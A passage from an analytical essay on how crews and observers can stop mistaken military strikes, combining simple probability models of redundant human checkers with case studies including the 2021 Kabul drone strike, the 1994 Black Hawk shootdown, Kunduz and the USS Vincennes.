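Sometimes one aircraft fires a laser-guided missile while another aircraft, or a soldier on the ground, points the laser. The shooter then can't divert the missile, so a stop call that reaches only the shooter will fail. Before launch, the crew should decide who will move the laser and make sure that person can hear the call.

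### Buying time

A direct voice channel between the people watching and the people controlling the weapon saves the 10 seconds that the crew in the example loses by using chat. Mason writes that any of the outside agencies watching a British Reaper strike could revoke permission to fire at any stage. That power is much more useful to an agency that can speak to the crew than to one that has to send a message. Adding people makes the channel more crowded, though a force can limit this by letting all the analysts listen but allowing most of them to speak only to make a stop call. An intelligence agency may also be unwilling to put its people on a channel it does not control.

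A crew can also pause before release, for example by holding fire for 15 seconds after everyone is ready. The delay carries little risk when the target is a parked vehicle and nobody is under fire. But in those 15 seconds a moving target may reach a crowded street, an aircraft may pass the point from which it can release, or soldiers waiting for the bomb may be overrun. The pause is also useless if everyone spends it staring at the crosshairs, so someone needs a task, such as searching the edges of the picture for people who were not there before.

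Choosing a weapon that the crew can divert moves the deadline for stopping the attack from before launch to after it. In the example, this gains 22 seconds, which is the 30-second flight less the 8 seconds the missile needs to move clear. In return, the crew has to find and approve a safe area, keep the laser working until impact, and perhaps accept a weapon that suits the target less well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual warns that arranging a post-launch abort slows an attack, and advises against it unless there is time. A dense city may have no safe area, and the manual urges particular caution there.

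Spacing out the shots makes the later ones easier to stop. When a helicopter fires several Hellfires in the manual's script, at least 8 seconds separate them so that the laser can shift to the next target. That gap also gives somebody a chance to stop the second missile after seeing what the first one hit, though the crew in the example would need 11 seconds to notice a problem and hold fire.

### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

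In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for a California-based aid group. Three of his children died with him, and some of the children killed were as young as two, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021).

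Three days earlier, an attack at the airport by the Afghan branch of Islamic State had killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that the strike cell (the team that ran the operation) and the leaders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. Some of the intelligence was contradictory, but one recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Corolla.

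As many as six Reapers were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to the group. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there, and the strike cell followed it for the next eight hours.

Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop, driving colleagues around and loading containers of water to take home, but the analysts watching him thought he was preparing an attack. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, drew on 66 partly redacted pages of the military's first investigation, which the New York Times had obtained by suing. The analysts judged that one package contained explosives because of its size and how carefully the men handled it. They also thought his "erratic route" was meant to avoid surveillance.

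By McKenzie's timeline, the car backed into the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51 in the afternoon. A man shut the gate behind it, and one official took this as a sign that he was part of the plot. The missile hit at 4:53. McKenzie said that the strike cell fired then because it thought hitting a stationary car would reduce the risk to civilians, and that it set the missile to explode inside the car for the same reason. Khan reports that the team also expected the courtyard walls to protect people in the street. The strike cell had reported only two people in the courtyard, both adult men.

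There may have been less need to hurry than the team felt. One person told the investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been put off until the next day, but the team worried about losing the car. McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but later in the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions may be fair, since the team watched for eight hours and then decided quickly. The threat was also real, as militants fired rockets at the airport the next day. Times journalists identified the vehicle they used as another white Toyota.

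### When somebody saw the children

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and found that evidence of a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The strike cell did not see it. Said had watched the footage and thought missing it was understandable. "It is 100% not obvious," he said in Euronews' *Pentagon watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), adding that a viewer had to be looking for the child.

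The CIA saw the danger too late to stop the strike. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, cite three sources who said the agency sent an urgent warning just after the launch that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car. The missile hit seconds later. Khan confirmed that children had been visible from a CIA drone moments before impact. The pages she obtained mention a surveillance drone outside military control but do not record what was visible from it.

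The accounts differ on how long the crew watched the courtyard. McKenzie's times leave about two minutes between the car's arrival and the impact, while CNN's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle* gives up to four or five minutes. If Said's two minutes are counted back from launch and the missile flew for about half a minute, the child appeared roughly two and a half minutes before impact. That is around when the car drove in on McKenzie's timeline, but on CNN's the crew may already have been watching the courtyard for a couple of minutes.

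They also differ on how soon the military knew that the strike might have killed civilians. McKenzie said the strike cell reviewed its footage after reports of civilian casualties came in, and found a few partly hidden forms moving in the compound. But the investigation's witness statements show that several officials and members of the strike team heard within 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Two to three hours after the strike, analysts who had reviewed the video frame by frame concluded that three children were dead. Central Command still said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths.

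### Whether a stop was still possible

The child first became visible 120 seconds before launch, but nobody noticed. With the delays in the example, an observer needs to see a child 11 seconds before launch to prevent it, or 21 seconds before if the warning goes by chat, so even the slower route would have left more than a minute and a half to spare. Confirming that a child was there would very likely have mattered, since the NZ Herald reported that it would probably have led the team at least to consider a fuller assessment of the target.

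An investigator who knows that children died will find them on the video more easily than a crew looking for a bomber, and Said's remark supports this. But if only somebody looking for a child would have seen one, the crew needed somebody whose job was to look for children. This would not have guaranteed a stop, because the evidence was faint and the same belief about the car might have influenced that person too.

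By the time the CIA gave its warning, it was probably too late to stop the strike. The crew in the example needs 13 seconds after an observer speaks to relay the call, act and move the missile clear, and CNN's sources described the time left only as "seconds". The Hellfire is suited to post-launch abort, but that would have helped only if the crew had already approved a place to send the missile, which would have been hard to find in a crowded neighbourhood.

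A faster link to the CIA might have helped if the agency's analysts had seen the children before launch, but the published accounts do not establish that they had. It is also unclear whether the agency knew the military was about to fire. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, told CNN that if the military had asked the agency to look for reasons to fire or hold back, the agency's answer should have been able to affect the launch.

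### What the review recommended

Said found no violation of the law. KTVZ quotes him as blaming "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to existing beliefs, and communication breakdowns. Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* notes that Said also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed. Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's aid group, told reporters he was deeply disappointed by a review that found a mistake but nobody who had acted wrongly.

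According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said recommended a better cross-check of how a strike team interprets what it sees, including asking what else it could be. He also called for a review of how strike cells assess whether civilians are present. The first investigation had also recommended better coordination. In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a wider plan that included training on cognitive bias and new cells to assess civilian harm. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General evaluated the strike separately that month, but its report, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), is classified.

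Said's recommendations address the right problem, because the failure in the two minutes before launch was a failure to notice. But a cross-check can help in two minutes only if the reviewer is already watching the live video and can speak directly to the crew. If the strike cell has to find a reviewer, send the footage and wait for an answer, the review has to happen earlier in the day. An earlier review might catch a mistake about the car, but it cannot detect a child who walks into the courtyard just before launch.

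## How many checks help, and when more do not

After the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general recommended a better cross-check of what strike teams think they are seeing. In practice, that means adding another person who can object, which gives the crew one more chance to catch a wrong attack but also one more chance to stop a sound one by mistake. Both chances grow with the size of the crew, but a large crew can still be much less safe than it looks, as a simple probability calculation shows.

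### Four people, one voice or two

Suppose n people watch every proposed attack and any one of them can stop it. Each person catches a wrong attack with probability p and wrongly stops a sound one with probability f. Assume for now that their judgements are independent, so one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. The probability of a missed stop is (1 − p)ⁿ, because all n people have to miss the error. The probability of a false stop is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, because one mistaken objection is enough.

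In a hypothetical crew of four, each person catches 60% of wrong attacks and stops 3% of sound ones. All four miss a wrong attack only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), whereas one person alone would miss 40%. But the crew also stops 11.5% of sound attacks, nearly four times as many as one person would.

A force that finds this too disruptive could require two people to object before an attack stops. A wrong attack then goes ahead if nobody or only one person objects. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, or 17.9% for the invented crew. False stops fall to 0.5%, because two people rarely object to the same sound attack.

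If most proposed attacks are sound, the percentages for sound attacks apply to many more cases than the percentages for wrong ones. If 20 of every 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong, a one-voice rule lets through about 0.5 wrong attacks and stops 112 sound ones. Requiring two voices to stop an attack lets through 3.6 wrong attacks and stops 5 sound ones. The two-voice rule therefore lets through about 3 more wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals and stops 107 fewer sound ones. On these figures, the one-voice rule is better if a wrong attack does more harm than 35 false stops.

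That choice is easy when a false stop only delays a strike on a parked car, but not when soldiers are about to be overrun.

The one-voice rule also makes stops less credible. Only about 20 of the 132 stops per 1,000 proposals are justified, so a pilot will learn that whoever calls "abort" is usually wrong. With two voices, about three stops in four are justified, but nobody has full stop authority. If only one person has seen a child, that person must first persuade a colleague, which takes seconds the crew may not have. A force could instead let one person pause the attack and have a second help decide whether to cancel it. Most of the 112 false stops would then be short interruptions, though the second person might wrongly dismiss a good objection.

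Each additional person prevents fewer wrong attacks than the one before. Under the one-voice rule, for every 1,000 proposals, adding a second person to a lone checker prevents 4.8 wrong attacks and causes 29 more false stops, or about 6 false stops for each wrong attack prevented. Adding a fifth person prevents only 0.3 wrong attacks and causes 26 more false stops, or about 85 for each wrong attack prevented.

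### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines the same trade-off in organisations that choose projects. It compares two ways of arranging two evaluators who both make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from both. In a "polyarchy", either can approve it, just as an inventor turned down by one company can try another. If each evaluator approves a given project with probability q, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability q(2 − q), so the polyarchy accepts more of both the good projects and the bad ones.

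A targeting crew in which any member can stop an attack is a hierarchy in this sense, even if all its members hold the same rank, because the attack goes ahead only if nobody objects. If two people check the attack and both must object to stop it, the crew is a polyarchy.

The two arrangements give different results only when the checkers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether the disputed attacks are usually sound or wrong. Two checkers from the invented crew would disagree about 67 of the 1,000 attacks, 57 of them sound and 10 wrong. Stopping on a split decision is therefore worthwhile if one wrong attack does more harm than about 6 false stops. If poor intelligence raised the number of wrong proposals from 20 to 100, the checkers would disagree about roughly 52 sound attacks and 48 wrong ones, and the case for letting one person stop the attack would be much stronger.

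This calculation treats the error rates as fixed, but people adjust their standards to what they expect others to do. Sah and Stiglitz show that evaluators in a hierarchy should be more willing to approve a doubtful project, because someone else also checks it. This adjustment can change which arrangement is better. In their worked example, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad, the reverse of the result with fixed error rates.

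In a targeting crew, an analyst who knows that three other people can stop the attack might reasonably keep quiet about a faint doubt. If everyone did this, the crew would make fewer false stops without necessarily becoming less safe. But this works only if the other three are actually checking and can see things that the analyst cannot. Sah and Stiglitz's formulas assume independent judgements, which are hard to get from people watching the same video.

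*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the two economists' analysis to committees. It asks how many members a committee should have and how many of them must agree, weighing better decisions against the cost of more evaluation. For a targeting crew, more evaluation takes time, so the best number of evaluators may be two for a strike planned over several days and one for a missile already in the air.

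### When the same picture misleads everyone

A common-cause error misleads several checkers at once because they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose that in one wrong attack in five, everyone sees the same misleading picture and nobody can catch the mistake. If each person still catches 60% of all wrong attacks, they must catch 75% of those that can be caught. A crew of four then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁴, or 20.3%, of wrong attacks, almost all because of the shared picture, compared with 2.6% when the checks were independent.

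The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 20 are wrong.

| Crew and rule | Wrong attacks that go ahead, independent checks | Wrong attacks that go ahead, one in five misleads everyone | Sound attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 8.0 | 8.0 | 29 |
| Two people, one voice stops | 3.2 | 5.0 | 58 |
| Four people, one voice stops | 0.5 | 4.1 | 112 |
| Eight people, one voice stops | 0.01 | 4.0 | 212 |
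| Four people, two voices needed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

Adding people cannot reduce the misses below 20% of wrong attacks, or 4 attacks. Doubling the crew from four to eight prevents almost no more wrong attacks and adds about 100 false stops. A commander who tested each person separately would not detect the common error, because individuals catch 60% of wrong attacks with or without it. It shows only in how often the whole crew misses the same attack.

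Requiring two voices to stop an attack also looks better when errors are shared. It then lets through only 0.75 more wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals than the one-voice rule, compared with 3 more when errors are not shared. The smaller difference does not settle which rule is better, because in each additional wrong attack somebody saw the mistake and could not stop it.

Engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment. *Redundancy Killers*, an engineering paper, describes two ways in which supposedly separate parts can fail together: one failure causes the other, or an outside event causes both. In 1989, an engine exploded on a DC-10 airliner and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. Volcanic ash, by contrast, can stop every engine on an aircraft without any engine damaging another.

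People can fail together in the same two ways. If an analyst wrongly says that a man is carrying a rifle, the sensor operator may start to see a rifle too. If a blurred video feed makes a shovel look like a rifle, it can mislead both of them even if they never speak. Keeping people from influencing each other helps with the first problem, but the second requires a different source of information.

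### Making checks independent

The most obvious remedy is a separate sensor, such as a second camera at an angle that may show a child hidden from the first by a wall. But another sensor does little to correct a false belief about what the images mean. In Kabul, more video of Ahmadi loading water containers would mostly have given the same people more chances to misread it.

Giving checkers separate information addresses that problem more directly. A force could show one analyst the live video without the tip that led the crew to the target, and ask for a description before the analyst hears anyone else's. If the analyst sees a man delivering water and everyone else sees a bomber, the crew has learned that its conclusion depends on the tip. Hospitals can apply the same principle by having a second nurse calculate a drug dose from the prescription instead of reviewing a colleague's answer.

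An analyst who knows less will also object to some sound attacks that the missing information would have explained. Suppose one of the four people in the invented crew works this way and wrongly stops 10% of sound attacks instead of 3%. The crew then makes about 63 more false stops per 1,000 proposals. If the arrangement cuts the share of wrong attacks that look sound to everyone from one in five to one in ten, it prevents about 2 wrong attacks. This works better than adding four ordinary checkers, who would cause about 100 more false stops and prevent almost no wrong attacks.

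Checkers can also answer different questions. While most of the crew decides whether the driver is a bomber, one person can look for children and another for an innocent explanation of his behaviour. These checks are partly independent even when everyone uses the same screen, because each person looks for different evidence. But asking different questions will not help if the picture is wrong or too blurred to show a child.

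### Checking less because others check

Adding people can also make each of them less careful. Psychologists call this drop in effort on a shared task social loafing. It differs from the sensible adjustment that Sah and Stiglitz describe, because the person may stop looking.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which 46 people did three tasks at once, imitating work in a chemical plant. One task was to monitor an automated process. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone, to work with a crewmate who was supposedly monitoring the same process, or to work with a crewmate and get feedback afterwards on their own monitoring. People who thought they had a crewmate and did not expect feedback cross-checked the automation significantly less than people in either of the other groups. They were also more likely to miss unexpected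 failures.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments on whether this loss of effort cancels the benefit of a second monitor, and whether individual feedback helps. Participants again monitored and cross-checked an automated system while doing other work, alone or with a partner. As the paper's subtitle indicates, two people do not catch more than one if both monitor less carefully.

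Laboratory tasks with no lives at stake may overstate how much a strike crew would slacken. They may also understate it, since drone crews can watch a quiet house for hours. The experiments are better evidence that a second checker can change the first one's behavior than of how much it would change in a military crew.

In the probability model, adding a person makes a crew safer only if attention doesn't slacken too much as the crew grows. Suppose checks are independent and each person catches 60% of wrong attacks before someone joins. Adding a second person does harm only if each then catches less than 37%. For a fourth person the threshold is 50%, and for a fifth it is 52%. In a large crew, even a modest loss of attention can outweigh the benefit of the extra person.

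Individual feedback may help, because the people who expected it checked more than those who did not. A crew could record what each member reported before a strike and review it with them afterwards. It could also give each person a part of the picture to watch, so nobody can assume a colleague is covering it. But then only one person may be watching each part, and the crew loses some of the overlap it wanted from having several people.

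After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make these sites less secure through similar effects, namely common-cause errors (he calls them "common-mode" errors), shirking, and overcompensation, which means taking greater risks because one feels better protected.

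In a targeting crew, overcompensation would occur among the people who propose and approve attacks. A commander who trusts four people to catch mistakes might accept weaker evidence. Suppose this doubles the number of wrong proposals, from 20 to 40 per 1,000. If one wrong proposal in five misleads everyone, the crew of four lets through 8.1 per 1,000 proposals, slightly more than the 8.0 that a lone checker would let through under a more careful commander.

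The evidence that this happens is weaker than the argument for it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. But a simulation that starts from Sagan's hypotheses can show only that they are coherent, not how often real guards behave this way. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about numbers but do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same is true of targeting crews, because even with the common error, four people who keep working properly miss about half as many wrong attacks as one person.

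### The Black Hawk shootdown of 14 April 1994

Two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear daylight, killing all 26 people aboard, including allied officers and Kurdish representatives. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that kept Iraqi aircraft away from the Kurds. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the Air Force's investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which shows how many people had a chance to prevent the attack.

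The F-15 pilots had to search the zone before other aircraft entered, and did not know that the Black Hawk helicopters were already there. The day's flight schedule listed the Black Hawks "as required" and gave no times. When the fighters' radar found two slow-moving aircraft, the pilots tried to identify them electronically but did not get a consistent friendly reply. They twice reported the unknown contacts to an AWACS, a radar aircraft over Turkey whose crew had to identify unknown aircraft and direct the fighters. Nobody on the AWACS told the pilots about the Black Hawks.

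Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once. The leader looked at them for 3 or 4 seconds and took them for Hinds, a helicopter Iraq used. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. The leader asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman replied "Tally two". The leader shot down one helicopter, then told the wingman to shoot down the other.

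| Who might have stopped it | What they knew | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lead pilot | He had seen the helicopters briefly and saw no Iraqi flag | He believed they were Iraqi |
| Wingman | He had seen two helicopters for 2 or 3 seconds, from further away | He had not identified them, but did not make this clear |
| AWACS crew | Black Hawks had entered the zone, and the radar was receiving friendly signals | Nobody connected them with the fighters' contacts |
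| Airborne commander on the AWACS | The fighters had gone to identify unknown helicopters | He did not expect them to fire so soon |
| Black Hawk crews | They knew who they were | They were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighters |

The wingman's reply shows how a crew can count a check that nobody made. The Air Force investigators thought the leader reasonably took "Tally two" to mean that the wingman had also seen two Iraqi Hinds. The wingman said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. A military judge who examined the charges against the wingman concluded that the leader had probably announced the attack before getting the reply, so it may not have influenced him. On either account, the identification rested on one pilot's glance. The wingman later told GAO, "We should have taken another pass".

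The AWACS crew had much better evidence, because it came from the helicopters' identification signals rather than their shape. The radar began receiving those signals intermittently about seven minutes before the shootdown. They became more frequent over the next three minutes and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. Before that, the crew had about five minutes to connect the friendly signals with the unknown contacts.

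Several officers shared that job. One controller handled coalition aircraft travelling to and from the zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and a senior director supervised both. A separate team tracked aircraft that did not belong to the operation. In his book *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes the crew's failure to intervene partly to diffuse responsibility. When several people can act, each may assume that somebody else will. The case is the military counterpart of the chemical plant experiment, but nobody assigned crews at random, so poor training or confusing screens might explain some of the failure.

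Snook also describes "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. The shootdown has several likely examples. The written order required fighter pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne commander, but the F-15 pilots spoke only to a controller. The investigators thought that reporting directly to the commander "may not have been common practice". Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the wrong identification code inside the zone and that nobody had corrected them. That code should not have prevented the F-15s from getting a friendly reply, and investigators never established why they got none. Someone who designs a crew from its written procedures may therefore count checks that its members no longer make.

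The airborne commander had the authority to stop the fighters. The Air Force report quoted a former commander who said he had no such authority, but GAO found this was wrong. About a week earlier, an officer in the same post had told F-15 pilots to "knock off" an interception, and had to call several times before they obeyed. The director of operations backed him and told the fighter unit's representative that the officer's word was final. On 14 April, the officer on duty heard the fighters call that they were going to identify the helicopters by sight. He was considering whether the Iraqis had set a trap, and thought he still had time. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a direct report from the pilots would have changed the outcome.

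A mistaken stop would have done very little harm. The helicopters were not threatening anyone, and the ground-based mission director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them before they left the zone. The operation's commander thought the pilots were in a hurry partly because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes later and the two fighter communities were rivals. Such pressure affects how readily people object as well as how quickly they fire.

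According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster*, the fighter pilots had four means of radio communication, but none put them in touch with the people they were about to shoot. An official involved in the later disciplinary inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. Many had common causes, so they were not 130 independent failures. The missing flight times, for example, left both pilots unprepared to see friendly helicopters.

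The shootdown was only partly a common-cause error. The AWACS crew had independent information that could have corrected the pilots' mistake, and the Black Hawk crews knew they were friendly. The probability model would count all these people as checkers, but it assumes that anyone who catches an error can stop the attack. Sah and Stiglitz make the related point that a veto works only if the person who rejects a project tells the others. A force that gives people separate information to keep their judgements independent must also give them a direct way to reach whoever is about to fire.

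The military began making changes the next day. It added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule, gave Black Hawk flights radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on the rotor blades. It also required aircraft, before entering the zone, to get spoken confirmation that their secure identification signal worked. These measures mostly gave existing checkers better information or a way to pass it on. Based on the model's figures, they probably did more good than adding another controller to watch the same screens would have.

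## Why people with doubts do not stop an attack

The Black Hawk crews had no way to speak to the pilots who shot them down. In the next three attacks, somebody voiced a doubt before the first shot and colleagues heard it, but nobody stopped the attack in time. The official investigations trace each doubt from the person who had it towards the person who could have acted on it.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

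US special forces and Afghan soldiers were operating in the village of Khod, in southern Afghanistan, when a Predator drone found three vehicles on a road about seven miles away. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that the Americans mistook the vehicles for a Taliban force trying to reach their flank. They had some reason to think so, because intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack them, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers buying stock, and families with children.

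The ground commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait. His controller stressed that he needed positive identification before anyone could drop a weapon. This condition was right, but it also gave the drone crew in Nevada something to look for. In the crew's recorded conversation, which the military later released, the sensor operator says he had been hoping to make out a rifle.

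Video analysts in Florida raised the doubt by reporting over chat that they saw at least one child. When the mission coordinator read this out, the sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles, and asked why they had not said "possible" child.

When the crew later described the group to the controller, it mentioned two "possible children". The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew replied that they were about twelve, more like adolescents, and both sides agreed that someone of that age with a weapon was just as dangerous. Each change in wording was small and defensible given the blurred picture, but together the changes turned a reason to hold fire into a description of young fighters.

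American helicopters fired on the vehicles about three hours after the analysts first reported a child. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, found that the drone crew had led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes his finding that signs to the contrary were "ignored or downplayed". He also found that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the commander the evidence and analysis he needed, according to the Southeast Missourian's *U.S. drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*.

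The analysts could report their doubts only to the people who disagreed with them. Geographical Imaginations reports that their operations commander in Florida was worried enough to start "beefing up the crew". Extra analysts could have produced more observations, but these would have gone to the same pilot through the same chat window.

### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

An American AC-130, a gunship that circles its target and fires from its side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that belonged to the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF). Hickman (2016), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, counted at least 30 dead and about 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the dead at 42, including 14 of its staff.

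Hickman, the US Army general who led the investigation, found that nobody on the gunship knew it was firing on a hospital. The hospital had been on the military's no-strike list, a register of protected places, for almost a year. But the crew took off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing or any chart of protected sites. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but the aircraft's data link failed before the message arrived.

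Afghan special forces were planning to raid a building that belonged to the Afghan intelligence service, and the American ground commander wanted the gunship to support them. His controller passed the building's coordinates to the crew. The gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates led the camera to an empty field. The operator of the television camera searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. When the navigator asked whether it was the right place, the controller checked with the ground commander, who checked with the Afghans, and the answer was yes. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound, and they did not tell the crew this.

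The crew then nearly discovered the mistake. Once the gunship was back over the city, the camera operator re-entered the coordinates, and this time the camera pointed at a different compound, the real objective. He described what he saw and asked for more confirmation, saying he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before anyone declared people hostile.

The navigator answered "Copy". The pilot, who was listening on the same internal channel, did not reply.

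The navigator asked the controller for a better description. But he told him only that the coordinates had led to an open field, which was true of the first attempt, and left out that they now led to another compound. The controller therefore could not tell that the crew had two candidates and had picked the wrong one. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arch-shaped gate on its north side. The hospital had a covered gate on the north side, and the crew discussed whether the cover counted as an arch and decided that it did. One member later wrote that the crew had known with "100% certainty" that the camera was on the right compound. Hickman noted that the controller's description would fit a typical Afghan urban area.

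The camera operator had other doubts. When the controller asked the crew to "soften the target", nobody aboard was sure what he meant. The operator called him "very vague" and could not tell whether he meant armed people or "just anybody". The crew saw nobody carrying a weapon but never told the ground commander. Shortly before firing, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the middle of the compound, and the controller said yes. Hickman criticised the navigator's "leading" communication. With this question, the navigator described what the crew was looking at and invited the ground force to agree. Asking the controller to describe the building's shape might have tested the identification a little better, though the ground force still depended on what the Afghans told it. The crew could also have read out the coordinates of the compound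 on its screen, but it did so only in a garbled satellite message less than a minute before firing, which nobody acknowledged.

By then, the ground commander believed that the Afghan convoy was pinned down by gunfire near its objective. The convoy was about nine kilometres away, and nobody was shooting at it. The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds in half an hour.

### Questions while the guns were firing

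At 2:19, MSF's country representative phoned the special operations headquarters at Bagram and said an airstrike was hitting the hospital. Headquarters asked the gunship for its target's coordinates, then asked whether the strike was affecting the Kunduz Trauma Center "to the south". The crew replied that all its fire was falling on or around the T-shaped building, which was the trauma centre.

An officer compared the coordinates and told the operations centre at 2:33 that the gunship was hitting the hospital. According to Hickman's timeline, headquarters never called "check firing" or "cease fire". It contacted the ground commander instead, and the controller then asked the crew whether it could "cease fire mission on objective". By Hickman's account, the gun had fired its last round at the hospital a minute before the controller asked. CENTCOM's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike*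 says the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. By these accounts, the strike ended 18 or 19 minutes after MSF's first call. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan thought it took 30 minutes.

Headquarters had reason to ask questions, because there was fighting all around Kunduz and it did not know at first who was firing at the hospital. But it could have stopped the gunship while it found out. "Check firing" means only an immediate pause, yet headquarters treated it as an order that had to wait for the facts.

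### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the American cruiser Vincennes shot it down over the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other. In the combat information centre, the control room where the crew tracks and fights ships and aircraft, an operator picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification.

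One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label, according to Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose review is included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Crowe did not record the officer's exact words or any reply. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that another crew member, the coordinator for air defence, had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor found nothing, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late. The check was sensible, but its wrong result made the F-14 seem more likely.

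Captain Will Rogers also hesitated. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next minute and a half, a petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, using every gap on the command channel and reportedly yelling by the end. The ship's recordings and the petty officer's own console both showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily.

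The captain's main adviser on air defence passed these reports on as fact. His console would have shown the climb, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he trusted the people reporting it. Doctors who studied the case for the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject or misperceive information that does not fit.

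The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Rogers had known of the approaching aircraft for about four minutes, and by Crist's estimate he had less than one minute to decide. Crowe argued that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and added that the proof never came.

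That standard of proof explains why the officer's suggestion had so little effect. The officer raised only the possibility that the aircraft was an airliner, and Crowe's standard required proof. There is a case for that standard on a warship, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate Stark by mistake a year earlier and killed 37 of its crew. But a crew that works to this standard needs somebody to look for the proof. The aircraft's altitude was on a screen in the room, and the frigate Sides, 18 miles away, was also tracking the airliner.

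### Where the doubts were lost

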